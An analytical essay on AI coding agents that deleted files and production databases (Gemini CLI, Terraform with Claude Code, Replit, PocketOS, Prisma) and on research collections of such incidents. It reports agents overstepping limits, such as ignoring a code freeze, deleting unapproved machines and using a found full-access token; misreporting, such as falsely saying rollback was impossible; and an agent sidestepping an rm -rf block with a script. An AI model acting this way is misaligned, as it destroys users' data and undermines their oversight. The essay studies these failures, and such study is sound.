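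In PowerShell, the other standard shell, `move` is another name for `Move-Item`. According to Microsoft's documentation, `Move-Item` doesn't create a missing folder. It gives the first file the folder's name and then reports that a file of that name already exists. Gupta's log is a PowerShell session, but Gemini CLI may have used a different shell for its own commands.

In the output that commenters examined, only subfolders remained in the old folder after the first `move`, and clippyplz found no file or folder with the new name on the desktop, where it should have been. Each of the four explanations conflicts with at least one of these observations.

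| What `move` did | Where the files should be | Conflicting clue |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrote each file with the next (Gupta) | One left, under the new name | Nothing has the new name |
| Stopped with an error (layer8) | All in the old folder | The old folder has no files |
| Created the folder (llm_nerd) | All in the new folder | Nothing has the new name |
| Renamed one file, then stopped (PowerShell) | One under the new name, the rest in the old folder | Both |

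Gemini CLI may not have run the commands as it displayed them. One commenter guessed that its shell tool blocked the half of the move that went outside the project but still carried out the deletion, though nobody showed that this happened.

The agent moved the files without checking the destination, and nobody has established where they went. Gupta's remedy doesn't depend on whether the files were overwritten. All four explanations assume that the folder was missing, and a listing after `mkdir` would have shown this. If `mkdir` did work and something else lost the files, the listing would have looked fine. The agent would then have needed to check the destination after the first `move`, which would at least have stopped it from moving the subfolders too.

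An agent can also build the check into the command by ending the target with a backslash, which means the target must be a folder. When a commenter called fireattack tried this with a missing folder, Windows reported that it couldn't find the path and moved nothing. This leaves no gap between the check and the move, but the agent has to remember the backslash.

### An agent's account of its own mistake

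Gemini's apology, in which it wrote of its "gross incompetence" and an "unacceptable, irreversible failure", became the best-known part of the story. The agent was guessing about what happened, as the word "likely" in its explanation of `mkdir` shows, so the apology is not a reliable account of the failure.

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model answers from the text in its prompt. That text includes the commands and their output, but not the computation that made the model choose `move`. The model has roughly the same evidence as a commenter reading the log, so it can't report an error message that the program dropped.

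A commenter called nullc suggested giving a model an invented history as if it were its own, then asking why it did those things. According to nullc, the model will readily supply motives for actions it never took. The test is informal, but one would expect this result from the way the loop works.

The tone of an apology isn't very informative either, because other users in the thread quoted similar remorse from Gemini during routine debugging, including "I am beyond embarrassed".

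There may be a further problem. The models that Wang and colleagues tested leaned strongly towards a wrong belief only after they had acted. If that holds more widely, an agent asked whether it had thought the folder existed could sincerely report a belief that it acquired only by acting as if it did. ("Sincerely" may be the wrong word for a language model, but the answer would be misleading even if nothing was trying to mislead.)

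Asking can still be useful. Another commenter, gpm, defended the practice because some interfaces hide some of the text the model receives, and because a model reads a long log much faster than a person. gpm had seen agents that couldn't tell whether a command had failed, or that received output cut too short to be useful. A developer can verify problems like these by checking what went into the prompt.

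It seems best to treat an agent's explanation as a hypothesis. The claim that "`mkdir` failed silently" can be tested, because a command normally returns a number when it finishes, with zero meaning success. A record of that number would show whether `mkdir` reported a failure and whether the agent's software passed it on. A reason the model wrote before acting is somewhat better evidence, because that text was already in the prompt when the model chose the command and could have influenced the choice.

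People also misdiagnose these incidents. In a case discussed on Hacker News, a user publicly blamed Claude Code for repeatedly wiping unsaved changes from a project. The user then found that the cause was a tool they had written and left running, which reset the folder at regular intervals, and published a correction. Gupta asked for corrections too, but the overwriting story was already in an incident database.

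### One command, two state files

The second case has a better witness, Alexey Grigorev, who teaches the tool that the agent used. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning, and he rented the servers and database for its course platform from AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He described the incident in a newsletter post, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026), and in a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

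The tool, Terraform, builds servers, databases and networks from a written description. It records what it has built in a state file.

- `terraform plan` compares the description with the record and lists the changes needed.
- `terraform apply` makes those changes.
- `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the record.

Terraform can check the current state of resources in the record, but it doesn't search the account for others. If a database is missing from the record, Terraform plans to build it, even if an identical one is already running. This is a bit like circumscription, since Terraform works as if nothing exists beyond what follows from the record.

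On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a new project's website to AWS. He wanted the new site to share a private network with the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, so he put both in one Terraform project. The agent advised him to keep them separate, but he overruled it.

He was also working on a new computer, and he thought the state file was in online storage when it was on the old machine. With no record to compare against, Terraform planned to build everything from scratch. Grigorev remembers a list of about a hundred items where he expected five or six. He had set the agent to run commands without asking him first, so it was running `terraform apply` while he was still wondering about the number. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates of the production infrastructure.

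Grigorev asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete them individually with Amazon's command-line tool. In the interview he recalls telling it not to touch production and to show him a list first. While the agent worked, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder, including the old state file, from the old computer. He believed the cleanup was finished and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old ones.

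The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice. Some duplicates were hard to delete individually, and the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, arguing that since Terraform had created them, deleting them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. At about 11 pm, the course platform's database, network, load balancers and servers were gone.

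| Moment | What the state file listed | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first `apply` | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the interrupted `apply` | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | Production | Production |

The agent's argument works in the second row. Let *D* be the remaining duplicates, *P* the production system and *R* whatever the state file lists. `terraform destroy` deletes *R*, so it removes the duplicates and nothing else exactly when *R* = *D*. Unpacking the archive made *R* = *P*. The agent's reason was that Terraform had created the resources, but this was equally true of *P* and *D*, so it couldn't show that the command would delete the right ones. The old state file also predated the duplicates and presumably didn't list them, in which case the command couldn't have removed them at all.

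The belief that the state file listed only duplicates was therefore stale, because it had been true until the agent itself made it false. Under Song and Cai's distinction, an agent can work out this kind of change from its own history, which should have contained the command that unpacked the archive. The agent could also have easily checked the file again. Terraform can print the state file's contents, and `terraform destroy` normally displays what it will delete and waits for someone to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips that confirmation.

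Without the full log, we can only infer that the agent held this belief. The agent gave its justification before running the command, which makes the justification stronger evidence. But Grigorev reports it in two versions, so at least one must be a paraphrase. In the newsletter, the agent calls `terraform destroy` "cleaner and simpler", and in the interview, it complains that deleting things one by one is boring. Both versions are about convenience, and neither mentions which state file was in the folder, so the simplest reading is that the agent didn't take the swap into account.

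Grigorev shared the false belief. He says he didn't know about the swap and was confident the cleanup couldn't affect production. His approval was supposed to catch such mistakes, but approval based on the same false assumption adds no protection. He thinks he wouldn't have made the mistake by hand, because he would never have unpacked a production state file into the working folder and then run `terraform destroy`. That seems plausible. The agent did the unpacking, and Grigorev, who would have understood what it meant, didn't see it happen.

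### The backups went too

At first Grigorev didn't panic, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 am. The event log showed that the latest backup had succeeded, but when he clicked on it there was nothing there. Deleting the database had also deleted its automatic backups, which he hadn't known would happen. This is an example of the ramification problem, since his belief that a backup existed was true until a side effect of the deletion made it false.

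Grigorev couldn't open a technical support ticket on his existing plan, so around midnight he upgraded to one that added about 10% to his bill. The platform held two and a half years of homework and projects, and while he waited he had to consider that all of it might be lost. He began planning how to reconstruct the current course, but thought the older ones couldn't be saved. Amazon's staff found a copy of the backup that customers can't see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The table of students' answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

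Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault. He had delegated `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` to the agent and relied on backups that he had never fully tested. In the Rootly interview, he says that he doesn't blame Claude and that the real problem was a process that let it reach production. But fault is separate from cause, and the agent's belief was false regardless of who was to blame.

His changes address most of that evening's mistaken assumptions. The state file is now in shared online storage, so a new computer can't silently start with an empty record. The database has deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and copies of the backups are stored outside Terraform's control. Every night an automatic job restores the latest backup to a fresh database and runs a simple query, so his evidence that the backups work is never more than about a day old. He also reads every Terraform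 plan and runs the commands himself, which takes up some of the time the agent used to save.

He is sceptical of rules that block particular commands. In the interview he retells a story from Twitter in which an agent that wasn't allowed to run `rm -rf` wrote a Python script that did the same thing. For serious systems, he prefers to give the agent no access to production. He hasn't done this himself because separate accounts seemed like too much overhead for one person.

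### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* (2026) used the word "allegedly" when describing the incident, and other outlets later covered it too.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) gives the fullest version. The developer was repairing software for analysing historical stock-option prices, and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment called the "mirror", which contained 614 junctions. These are Windows pointers that look like folders but lead elsewhere, in this case to the developer's working files.

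While clearing out the mirror, the agent followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

Git, which records a project's history, could not restore the files. Its index survived and still listed thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. Someone who checked only the index would have wrongly concluded that the files were recoverable.

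SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent mistook the junctions for ordinary folders. If so, the agent falsely believed that everything inside the mirror was a disposable copy, and it could have corrected that belief by checking what kind of entries the mirror contained.

The agent may instead have misunderstood its delete command. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* (2026), attributes the loss to a cleanup script that the agent wrote, which failed to recognise certain Windows links. An agent could know that a folder contains junctions and still write such a script if it assumed that the command would remove the junction and leave its target alone, which is true of some commands but not others. In that case, listing the mirror's contents wouldn't have corrected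 the false belief, but a trial run on a single junction pointing to disposable data would have.

The news reports don't establish which of these it was. They all rely on one deleted post, and its explanation may have come from the agent. The script and a record of what the agent had read before writing it would be much better evidence.

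## Case reports: production databases deleted by coding agents

The junctions in the mirror looked like folders of disposable copies but led to the developer's working files. An agent can misjudge a database in much the same way, because the addresses, ID numbers and settings it uses to reach one rarely show whether customers depend on the data. Between July 2025 and July 2026, agents wiped several live databases, and in most cases the agent or its user seems to have mistaken the live system for something safer.

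### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit. Replit's agent writes and runs programs from instructions in ordinary English, so users don't have to read the code. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin began posting about the project on 13 July, his fourth day. Gizmodo reports that the agent admitted to being "lazy and deceptive" on the seventh day and deleted the database on the eighth. That puts the deletion on 17 July, which is consistent with the 18 July date The Stack gives for Lemkin's post about it.

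The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. When he asked the agent what had happened, it said it had panicked when its database queries came back empty and had run commands without the required human approval.

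Disobeying an instruction is a different failure from being wrong about the system. The freeze prohibited changes regardless of what the agent believed, so the deletion would have violated it even if every table had been empty. There is good evidence that the agent disobeyed, since Lemkin complained publicly about the freeze at the time and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data.

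The evidence that the agent also had a false belief about the database is much weaker. A query can return no rows because the table is empty, because the query is wrong, or because the connection is to a different database. If the agent assumed the table was empty, it may have thought there was no data to lose. But this explanation relies on what the agent wrote afterwards, which is no more reliable than Gemini's apology.

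The agent also had no separate test database to confuse with the live one. In an announcement that PulseAugur quotes, Replit acknowledged that its apps had until then used a single database for both development and live customer data. SaaStr admits that the customer never expected preview and development to share "the same single database", so the best-documented false belief before the deletion was the customer's. SaaStr adds that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a freeze, which left the freeze as a written instruction that the agent could ignore.

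After the deletion, the agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, wouldn't work because the agent had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's quick-start documentation already described rollback as covering database changes, so the agent could have checked the documentation.

SaaStr files the statement under "AI Deception". Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made the answer up or not known about the recovery options. The published material doesn't settle this. Calling the statement a lie would require some evidence that the agent had information that the rollback would work, and it could also have been an unchecked guess. Even as a guess, it was dangerous, because a user who believes that the data is gone may stop looking for it. Lemkin told Fortune that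 he would have challenged the agent if he had known what he learned later. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* repeated the error even after the data was recovered, describing the deletion as having happened "without warning or rollback".

Masad called the deletion unacceptable and promised separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing the code. Replit released the separate databases in a test version that month and later introduced the planning mode as Plan Mode.

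According to Replit's documentation, the agent now can't modify the production database, though it can usually read live data through a read-only copy. It can still affect production indirectly, because when a user publishes an app, Replit copies the agent's structural changes from the development database to the live one. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename, the data in the live column is lost. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the last check is a person who has to understand what the agent did, as it was when Grigorev approved `terraform destroy`.

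### PocketOS and the borrowed token

On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database with a single request. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records, mainly for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the first thirty hours after the deletion in detail.

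The agent was doing a routine job in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a program's login details weren't the ones the service expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. For this it needed an access token. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task, which Crane had created for adding and removing web domains. The agent then sent this instruction to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway orders:

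`volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`

Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the whole thing took nine seconds.

The agent relied on at least three unchecked assumptions, including that the deletion would affect only staging. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed this and hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume's ID. This explanation is only a hypothesis, and it fits two different mistakes. The agent may have mistaken a production volume for a staging one, which it could have discovered by looking up where the volume was in use. Or it may have realised that both environments used the same ID but expected the command to delete only staging's part. It would have needed to read Railway's documentation on how volumes work to correct that belief.

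The agent also didn't know what the token allowed. Neither did Crane, who had assumed that a token made for domains could do nothing worse than change domains. If that had been true, Railway would have rejected the request and PocketOS would have lost nothing. But the agent had no good reason to count on a rejection, and was presumably trying to get the request accepted. A service accepting a token shows only that the token is technically sufficient, not that its owner meant it to be used for this purpose.

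Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. The newest backup Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. This indirect effect of deletion also surprised Grigorev, whose backups belonged to a database at Amazon.

Crane stresses that the agent broke explicit safety rules. The one that the agent quoted banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them, with a forced push and a hard reset as examples. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule didn't literally apply, but any sensible employee would see that it applied all the more, as the agent itself argued afterward. Like McCarthy's list of things that can go wrong with a rowboat, the rule covered only the dangers its writer had thought of. A second instruction, never to guess, did cover the case, but an agent can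 follow it only if it notices that it is guessing.

Crane restored the old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild three months of bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Meanwhile people were arriving at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of them. The payment system kept billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database. Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

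### Railway's version

Railway responded with a blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The post confirms the central facts, including the exact request and the agent's use of a token it found on the user's machine. The two accounts differ on how much access the token needed and whether the backups were gone.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so that every one of them is a master key. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access:

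- An account token reaches everything in the account.
- A workspace token reaches one workspace.
- A project token reaches one project, and can be limited to one environment within it.
- OAuth, a system for letting outside apps act for a user, grants only the permissions that the user has approved.

The PocketOS token was of the first kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick, and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required.

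Crane therefore seems to be wrong about environments, since a token limited to staging was available and would have stopped this deletion. Crane has a better case about operations, because the first three kinds of token limit only where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions no limit on what it can do there. This matters because PocketOS needed the token to manage web domains. If those domains served customers, even the narrowest suitable project token would have needed access to production and might still have been able to delete the volume.

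The disagreement about backups is partly about who could see them. Besides the backups that customers set up, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backup records and made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. On 27 April, three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used.

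So Crane was mistaken in believing that everything after January was lost, though the belief was reasonable given what a customer could see. Lemkin and Grigorev had been similarly misled. An agent had told Lemkin that his data was gone, and Grigorev had seen an empty backup page while Amazon still had a copy. A customer in this position should probably contact the hosting company before rebuilding, and avoid overwriting what is left.

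Before the incident, Railway delayed volume deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours but carried out those made through its API immediately. It now applies the delay to both, and also delays the deletion of backups. Crane noticed the loss almost immediately and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the delay would have saved PocketOS the whole weekend. A delay helps less when nobody notices the deletion before it takes effect.

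Railway also recommends that agents connect through a newer server with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. The PocketOS agent had been given no token for deleting volumes and went looking for one. An agent can do the same even with the newer server if a file still contains an old token with full access.

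Tom's Hardware had seen no statement about the incident from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

### Test databases that were live

In July 2026 two developers lost live data that an agent, or a tool it ran, had handled as test data. The first was Bruno Lemos, who had asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to generate sample records for testing on a local machine. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, the agent ran the project's tests on 13 July and then started a cleanup, which executed this command:

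`TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`

This empties the table `users` and every table that refers to it. Tests often do this so that each run starts from the same state. But the project's test database setting contained the address of the live database.

*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes a screenshot in which the model wrote that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". A person who ran the same tests with the same setting would presumably have emptied the same tables, though the quotation makes the mistake sound like the model's alone. The agent could have compared the test address with the live one before starting, but many developers would have trusted the setting too.

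Ticong cites a case from OpenAI's own testing, reported in the system card for GPT-5.6, a document describing the model's tests and risks. A user had approved the deletion of three named virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a larger one. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted their workspaces, possibly along with unsaved work. Better labels wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent already had all the information it needed to stop from the names. According to the system card, the model could assume that it was allowed to do anything that nobody had explicitly forbidden.

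OpenAI also investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted people's personal files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), said this most often happened when users had given the model full access without a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage a program can do. He explained that the model tried to point `HOME`, a setting that normally contains the path of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

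Sottiaux doesn't explain how the mix-up happened. The agent may have changed `HOME` in one command and deleted `$HOME` in a later one. If the later command ran in a fresh shell, `HOME` would have gone back to its normal value. The agent's belief about where `HOME` pointed would then have been stale, and the variable's name would not have shown the change.

### The shadow database

The second developer was using Claude Opus 5 to rework a personal website that compared software tools. The developer described the incident on Reddit, and *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault", 2026), on the Russian site SecurityLab, retells it in detail. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair structural problems on its own. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page dates the incident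 to 28 July.

Prisma is a tool for managing databases. It records changes to a database's structure in a series of files called migrations, each containing commands such as "add this column". Running all the migrations in order on an empty database should produce the current structure. Older versions of Prisma do this in a scratch database, called the shadow database, to work out what a new migration must contain. Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, because it is supposed to contain nothing of value.

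The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database. Prisma therefore emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from the project's migrations. These were out of date and did not include two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, so those tables disappeared completely. The reset affected all 22 tables, whose contents included nearly 130 entries about software tools as well as the site's users and reviews. A few minutes later the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Most of the content was recoverable from backups and other sources.

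SecurityLab writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. But the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database, so it may have known what the address led to. It could have chosen the "diff" command because comparisons usually change nothing, without knowing what Prisma does to a shadow database. In that case, its false belief was about the tool, and Prisma treated production as a scratch copy because the command instructed it to.

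An agent that is wrong about the address needs to check which database the address points to, while one that is wrong about the command needs to read Prisma's documentation, which warned against using the same address for the main and shadow databases because this might delete everything. The reports don't include what the agent wrote just before running the command, which would be the best evidence of which mistake it made.

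### Prisma's response

Two days later, Will Madden (2026) replied for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, arguing that such incidents are failures of tools more than of agents. Database tools have traditionally been designed for users who know what they are doing, and agents run into the resulting traps faster than people do. Madden admits that when older versions of Prisma couldn't interpret a database's state, they suggested a command that wipes it.

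Madden thinks warnings don't help much because the error message often includes the option that turns the protection off, and an agent trying to get a command to succeed will add it. Madden cites another incident in which a request to change one field ended with 87 deleted tables. The project's `.env` file, which stores settings such as addresses and passwords, pointed to the production database, and the tool didn't check for this.

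Prisma had already made some changes by then. Version 6.5 stopped offering to reset the database, and version 6.15 blocks the most destructive commands when it detects that an agent is running them, until a person consents. Prisma 8, which the post introduces, goes further:

- It has no command for resetting a database.
- It needs no shadow database, because it plans a migration by comparing two written descriptions of the structure, without connecting to anything.
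- It stores a marker in each database that records which version of the structure the database has, and runs a migration only if the marker matches the version that the migration starts from.
- It checks the database before and after each step of a migration, and skips a step whose result is already in place.

Removing the shadow database rules out this particular accident, since there is no longer an address to fill in wrongly. The checks before and after each step also help. They closely resemble the checks PLANEX made for Shakey, except that Prisma inspects the actual database rather than an internal model of it.

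The marker offers less protection than Madden suggests. The post lists a wrong `.env` file and a wrong connection address among the errors it catches, but the marker identifies only a database's structure, so it catches these errors only if the wrong database has a different structure. Suppose development and production are both at version 12, and an agent intends to test a migration from 12 to 13 on the development copy. If the address leads to production, the marker there also shows version 12, so Prisma runs the migration. Prisma can't block it, because the same migration is supposed to run in production later.

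Prisma lists the changes that would destroy data, so that someone can review them before they run. Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop an agent that has the production password from connecting directly and running any command. The company plans a service that runs migrations on its own servers, so that neither the agent nor the developer needs that password. Madden is also advertising a product, and the post gives no figures on how often agents lose data with the old or new version.

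### The Swedish television season

On 14 October 2026 Swedish media reported that an AI agent had deleted an entire season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* a month before its premiere. The story came from unnamed sources of the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, who said that the production company had given an agent access to the server with the finished episodes and that the agent had deleted the project beyond recovery (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, "TV4 postpones premiere"). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

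TV4 then investigated and denied the story, attributing the deletion to human error with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told *Aftonbladet* that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can re-edit the season, but the premiere has moved to 2027.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* mentioned TV4's finding of a "human factor", but its headline attributed the deletion to the agent. The article also suggested that the agent's job may have included managing files, though it noted that nobody had reported what the job was.

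"Human error" could include giving an agent too much access, but TV4 explicitly denies that AI was involved. TV4 might prefer a boring explanation, and the coverage doesn't say who deleted the episodes or how. But the only evidence that an agent did it comes from anonymous sources, with no log, screenshot or named product. Unless better evidence turns up, this case shouldn't count as a deletion by an agent.

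### Names that don't show what is live

In the database cases, the name or identifier of the target didn't show whether it was live.

| Case | What the agent had | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The app's only database | Development and live data together |
| PocketOS | A volume ID | A production volume |
| Lemos | The test database's address in the settings | The live database |
| Claude Opus 5 | An address given as the shadow database | The live database |
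| 87 tables | The connection in the `.env` file | The production database |

The PocketOS volume ID was a string of characters that didn't show whether the volume held production data. The names "test" and "shadow" are more misleading because they describe a database's intended use. Lemos's setting would have had the same name whether the address in it was right or wrong.

Copying can also break the connection between a name and its target. On Replit's older system, copying an app also copied the address of its database, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. The owner of the copy could easily have mistaken that database for a private place to experiment. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026.

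Instead of relying on the name of a test database, an agent can compare its address with the production address, but two different addresses can lead to the same data. Replit's documentation explains that some databases have one address for direct connections and another for pooled connections, which adds `-pooler` to part of the name. The agent has to compare the part of the address that identifies the database, which requires knowing how the hosting company builds its addresses.

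Replit also suggests checking the database for a recent event in the live app, such as a new order. This is a better test because it examines the data itself. If the agent finds an order from two minutes ago, the database is probably live. It could also be a staging copy made a minute ago, but an agent that mistakes staging for production usually just asks the user an unnecessary question. The absence of new orders is much weaker evidence. A small shop may sell nothing all night, so the agent shouldn't conclude from a few quiet hours that it can empty the tables.

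Replit now avoids relying on the name. The development and live databases both use a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, but in the agent's sessions it contains only the address of the development database. An agent that guesses wrong about the setting therefore can't reach the live data through it. This works for databases that Replit manages. Some users keep their live data with another company and store the database's address and password among the app's secrets, which the agent can check. In that case, the agent may again have to work out which database is live.

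## What collections of incidents show

The incidents described so far became public because somebody lost data and wrote about it. They show how an agent can come to act on a false belief, but they are too few and too dramatic to show how common this is. In 2026, five research teams published larger collections of failures. None of these collections has a category for unchecked or outdated assumptions. The closest categories contain between 9% and 32% of the failures, depending on the collection, but these percentages don't measure the same thing.

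### Where the reports came from

Two of the teams relied mainly on complaints from users. Many programs have a page on GitHub, a code-sharing website, where users can report problems, called issues. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) started with 16,586 issues about 13 coding models and tools. Three language models classified the issues by vote, leaving 789 that concerned safety. Three people read those and kept 547, dropping setup errors, feature requests and bugs that did no wider harm.

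*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, 205 of them from GitHub and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. Of these, 158 describe actual harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 only a weakness. The collection excludes cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action. That makes sense in a study of misuse, but it also rules out cases such as a user asking an agent to delete `data_tmp` when neither of them knows that it holds the only corrected measurements.

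The next two collections draw on news, company statements and security research. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records, merged from 602 candidates found in 17 kinds of source. Most of the records (285) describe a weakness that researchers reported or demonstrated, and only 5 of those led to actual harm. Another 92 describe failures with no attacker, and 87 of those caused harm.

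*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a project that used agents to search the web for reports and compare each one with the most detailed source available. Of 253 reports, 76 needed correcting and 2 contradicted their sources, including the story about the Swedish television season. The final catalogue has 199 incidents, 72 of which caused real-world harm. The most common harm was data loss, with 32 cases, and 62 of the 72 harmful incidents had no attacker.

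That last figure, 86%, depends heavily on which incidents the team included. In the registry, 81 records describe real harm from an action by a generative AI system, and only 34 (42%) are failures with no attacker. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, and put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group. Kumar and colleagues count both kinds of incident, which probably explains much of the gap.

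The fifth collection, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), draws on whole conversations instead of complaints. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects whose developers had made their logs public. The researchers used a language model to look for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. A second pass discarded nearly half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. This is the only one of the five collections to include sessions in which nothing went wrong.

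The collections also overlap, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. The Replit deletion is in both the registry and ROGUE-AI, and the two GitHub studies probably share some issues about Claude Code.

### Who decided the cause

Researchers often measure agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *p* is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. κ is 1 if they agree on every item, and 0.6 if they agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance.

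Al Hasan and Biswas report extremely high values of 0.93 and 1.00, but the test sets had only 30 and 39 issues, and the two assistants had just practised on 100 issues using the first author's categories. The figures show that people can learn one person's scheme, but not that the scheme finds the true cause.

Two language models labelled the incidents in ROGUE-AI, and their agreement (κ) ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 depending on the question. A third model settled the disagreements. When that model later labelled the 72 real-world incidents from scratch, it chose the same root cause for 55 of them. One of the researchers checked 30 incidents and agreed with every label, though accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at it independently.

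Cause was also the label people agreed on least in the coding sessions. Two people chose the same cause for 65 of 100 episodes, and the model that labelled the whole collection matched their final answer in 72. For the registry, a second person reviewed every label but could see the first person's choices, so Kumar and colleagues give no agreement figure. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed the results, but they don't give an agreement figure either.

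### The nearest categories to "did not check"

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the most serious failures come partly from a "lack of environmental grounding", meaning that agents don't base their actions on the actual state of the system. They use this phrase as a summary and don't label any issue in the collection with it. The table gives the closest labels in each study.

| Study | Label | Meaning | Share |
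|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Agentic hallucination | Plausible but false picture of the system | 136 of 547 (25%) |
| | Tool and API misconfiguration | Relied on training instead of inspecting the environment | 134 of 547 (24%) |
| | Contextual retrieval failure | Lost track of the true state | 105 of 547 (19%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Wrong target | Wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 23 of 72 (32%) |
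| Tang and colleagues | Premature action | Acted before learning enough about the project | 11% of 16,118 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Incorrect tool use | Understood the task but misused the tool | 27 of 290 (9%) |
| Kumar and colleagues | None | | |

The GitHub issues can each have several labels, so adding up the three shares would count some issues twice. Together the three labels could cover anywhere from 136 to 375 issues, or 25% to 69% of the collection. In one issue, Claude Code trusted an instruction file that was eight days out of date and concluded that a working login system was broken. It proposed deleting the code and rebuilding it, but went no further. Al Hasan and Biswas use this near miss to illustrate both agentic hallucination and contextual retrieval failure.

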